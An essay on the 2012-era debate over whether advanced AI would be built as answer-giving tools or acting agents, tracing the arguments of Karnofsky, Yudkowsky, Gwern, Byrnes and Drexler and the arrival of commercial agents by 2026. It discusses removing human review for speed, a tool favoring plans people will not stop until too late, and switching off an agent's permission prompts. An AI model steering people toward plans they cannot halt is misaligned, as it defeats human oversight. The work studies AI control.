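*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints the argument, distinguishes a tool from an agent by a single step. Both use the available data to calculate which action would best serve some purpose. The tool then reports that action, its likely results and some alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work" because programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in most software. A tool like this is an oracle in the broad sense, because it only produces answers, but he avoided the word "oracle" because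 he took it to mean an agent locked in a box.

Some people had objected that a tool must collect data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could print a request for more data and explain why it needed it. Once experience showed that some kinds of request were safe, its owners could stop reviewing them. Dropping review in this way is sensible engineering, but it is also how the system administrator's programs turn into agents.

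### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software acts without asking anyone. A computer rearranges its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first displaying a suggestion. People notice the programs that offer them options because they deal with those directly. In most other cases, human advice isn't worth the trouble of getting it. This is a good reply to Karnofsky's claim about defaults, although it doesn't show that a tool would be dangerous.

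Yudkowsky's main point was that building an oracle takes much the same work as building an agent, so he would have hired mostly the same people for either. A "Google Maps" for every problem would have to work out what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result. An agent needs nearly all of these abilities too.

Plans can be hard to explain. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Like Grace, Armstrong worries in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that people would judge summaries instead of plans, and he adds that people can abandon a plan halfway. A tool that ranks plans by how well they will turn out may therefore favor plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late.

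That problem arises if the score depends on whether people accept the plan and stick to it. Designers could instead score each plan as if people will carry it out in full. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the best advice doesn't have to be the advice people are most likely to accept. But he warns that competition may still favor systems whose messages are harmful but appealing.

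Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. He had come to think reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He had also expected people to be able to inspect a tool's reasoning, but modern neural networks made that look extremely hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought it more likely than before that the approach would be infeasible.

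### Why people would pay for agents

The independent writer Gwern argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people will prefer agents because agents get more done, and that agents will also become better at answering questions.

The claim about preference rests partly on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only one part of it gets faster. Suppose the council's oracle takes 30 minutes to plan the gate movements, and the engineer takes 30 minutes to check the plan. Removing her would cut the total from 60 minutes to 30. If a new oracle is 100 times as fast, the process takes 30.3 minutes with the engineer, which is only about twice as fast as before. Without her it takes 0.3 minutes, about 100 times faster than with her. In general, if people account for a fraction $h$ of the time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$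 times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing her gives a greater speed-up.

The person may also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

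Chess suits Gwern's argument because a lost game harms nobody and the goal is always clear. Where mistakes can do harm, an engineer who prevents one disaster in twenty years might justify all the hours she spends checking. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### Do agents give better answers?

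Gwern also claims that an agent gets better at answering questions, as well as at acting, by choosing which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to use.

Suppose the council has a computer simulation of its wall and wants to know the lowest river level at which the wall leaks, which is somewhere in a ten-meter range. An oracle that chooses its own simulation runs can start in the middle and halve the range with each run. Ten runs narrow it to less than a centimeter, because $2^{10}$ = 1,024. An oracle given only results for levels picked at random would need about 2,000 of them to do as well on average.

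DeepMind's AlphaGo, which Gwern also discusses, is a real example. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then became far stronger by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games.

Both systems benefited from choosing their own actions, but neither needs any power over the world outside its computer. AlphaGo explored on a simulated board, and the finished program could just recommend moves. The models trained to search became much better at answering questions while they could only read. So Gwern is right that a good oracle needs some of an agent's abilities, but this is a weaker reason to let it operate the flood gates.

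Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose to only answer. The proof holds for the best possible agent, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A council comparing two real systems would also care which one it could trust.

The claim is strongest for questions that only new experiments can answer, since an oracle has to wait for people to run them.

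### Stopping at oracles

Byrnes (*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, 2019) agreed that people would have economic reasons to build agents, but thought a world that stopped at oracles would be easier to maintain than one that allowed some general agents and forbade others. He assumed that researchers could make oracles safe and honest.

He argued that if an oracle isn't capable enough, people can ask it how to build a better one and make the changes themselves. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent.

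He then argued that people will have to coordinate at some point whatever they build, because even a safe agent will be less effective at some tasks than one with fewer restrictions. In his view, they might as well coordinate once they have oracles, which could already supply many of the benefits of advanced AI.

Stopping at oracles would also leave a technical barrier before the most dangerous systems. Byrnes thought that a rogue employee could easily remove the restrictions from a safe agent, but that turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. The rule would also be simple enough for outsiders to check, because a general AI would be allowed to do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen". He would still have allowed narrow robots and automated systems.

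The barrier is the weakest part of Byrnes's case. A short loop of ordinary code can turn a universal oracle into an agent if its owner allows enough questions and connects the answers to something that can act on them. Byrnes himself guessed that the barrier was "probably not that high". His first argument also undermines it, because an oracle that can design a safe agent can probably help design an unsafe one. The barrier would therefore depend mostly on who could use the oracle and what they could ask.

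Byrnes's argument about coordination is stronger. A ban on all general agents is easier to state than a limit on an agent's impact. In a 2022 note, he warned that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

### Drexler's services

Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and planning. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover every task without any single system pursuing its own goals across all of them. Some of the products would be agents built for limited tasks.

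In this picture, people have less incentive to build a general agent, because they can already get whatever it would offer from the services. In medical research, for example, one system might propose experiments while others analyzed data or predicted which proposals people would object to. But Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought somebody would probably build the agents unless others actively prevented it.

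In an exchange with Drexler on the Alignment Forum, a critic identified as Nate objected that splitting AI into services may miss "the heart of intelligence", which would make the separate AIs irrelevant. By contrast, Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services rather than one independent agent.

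Clark is right about how companies sell AI. But Drexler also expected developers to build broad abilities by combining specialized components, and a single general model now has many of those abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, answers physics questions, completes freelance projects and controls a simulated robot.

### From chatbots to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it could only reply with text and could not look anything up. Microsoft connected a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In March, OpenAI began giving some ChatGPT users plugins that let the model browse the web and run code.

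OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and by the end of the month an outside developer had published Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted the model for the next step and carried out its answers. Turning a chatbot into an agent was therefore easy, but Auto-GPT often got stuck, and making a good agent was harder.

The companies then trained their models for this kind of work. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld; Claude Fable 5.2 later scored much higher on part of a newer version of the test. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders.

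Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent released the next month, illustrates both sides of the 2012 debate. By default it asks permission before it changes a file, but users who find this slow can turn the requests off with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

Agents were ordinary commercial products by late 2026, but it is harder to say how much work they do. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding their use of agents in at least one area, and another 39% were experimenting. EY's *Five shifts reshaping the agentic AI economy* (2026) reports that 69% of technology executives surveyed in May 2026 saw the move from experiments to large-scale use as the biggest change in their AI strategy. That figure covers all AI, not just agents, and EY sells advice on adopting AI. Counting agents would not show how much work they do either.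 In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), a Slack executive predicted that companies would create hundreds of agents per employee and leave most of them idle.

These events largely confirm Gwern's claim about what people would pay for. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation: companies make AI agentic because their users want it. Yudkowsky's point about shared work also looks right, since the same model can answer a question or operate a computer. But that supports Karnofsky too, because people can still choose to run a very capable model as a tool, and he was wrong mainly about how often they would.

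The outcome was less obvious in April 2023, when Ben West asked, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, who had been right. One person replied that AI was clearly heading toward agents. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the new models were surprisingly general but "extremely non-agentic". That was a fair description of chatbots at the time, but it no longer is.

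### Could a rule keep AI to answering?

Companies have expanded their use of agents with little to stop them, so that growth doesn't show whether a rule like Byrnes's could have worked, or still could.

One difficulty with a rule against general agents is that companies would argue about where it applied. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagined a company that had profited from each upgrade to its automated systems. If told that the next upgrade would create a forbidden general agent, the company would insist that the system was still narrow. Another commenter suggested restricting sales of computer chips, since large data centers are expensive and easy to find. That could limit how powerful AI becomes, but it wouldn't favor oracles over agents, because both can run on the same chips.

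Narrower rules already exist. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, an engineer who approves everything the oracle suggests isn't really making the decision. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

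These examples involve decisions where mistakes can do serious damage and people can usually wait a little. A general rule would also have to cover programming and office work, where customers pay in large part to avoid that delay.

Restricting AI to answering questions could make a later failure worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang* (2024) argues that language models may become very good at planning before anyone builds capable agents, and that the first such agents could then use all of that skill at once. Its author expected people to build agents whatever the rules, and so considered whether building them sooner might be safer. The argument is weak if a ban would last, and by late 2026 developers were improving planning and action together anyway.

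Even LawZero, which wants to build an AI with no goals, expects its Scientist AI to work beside agents, as their guardrail.
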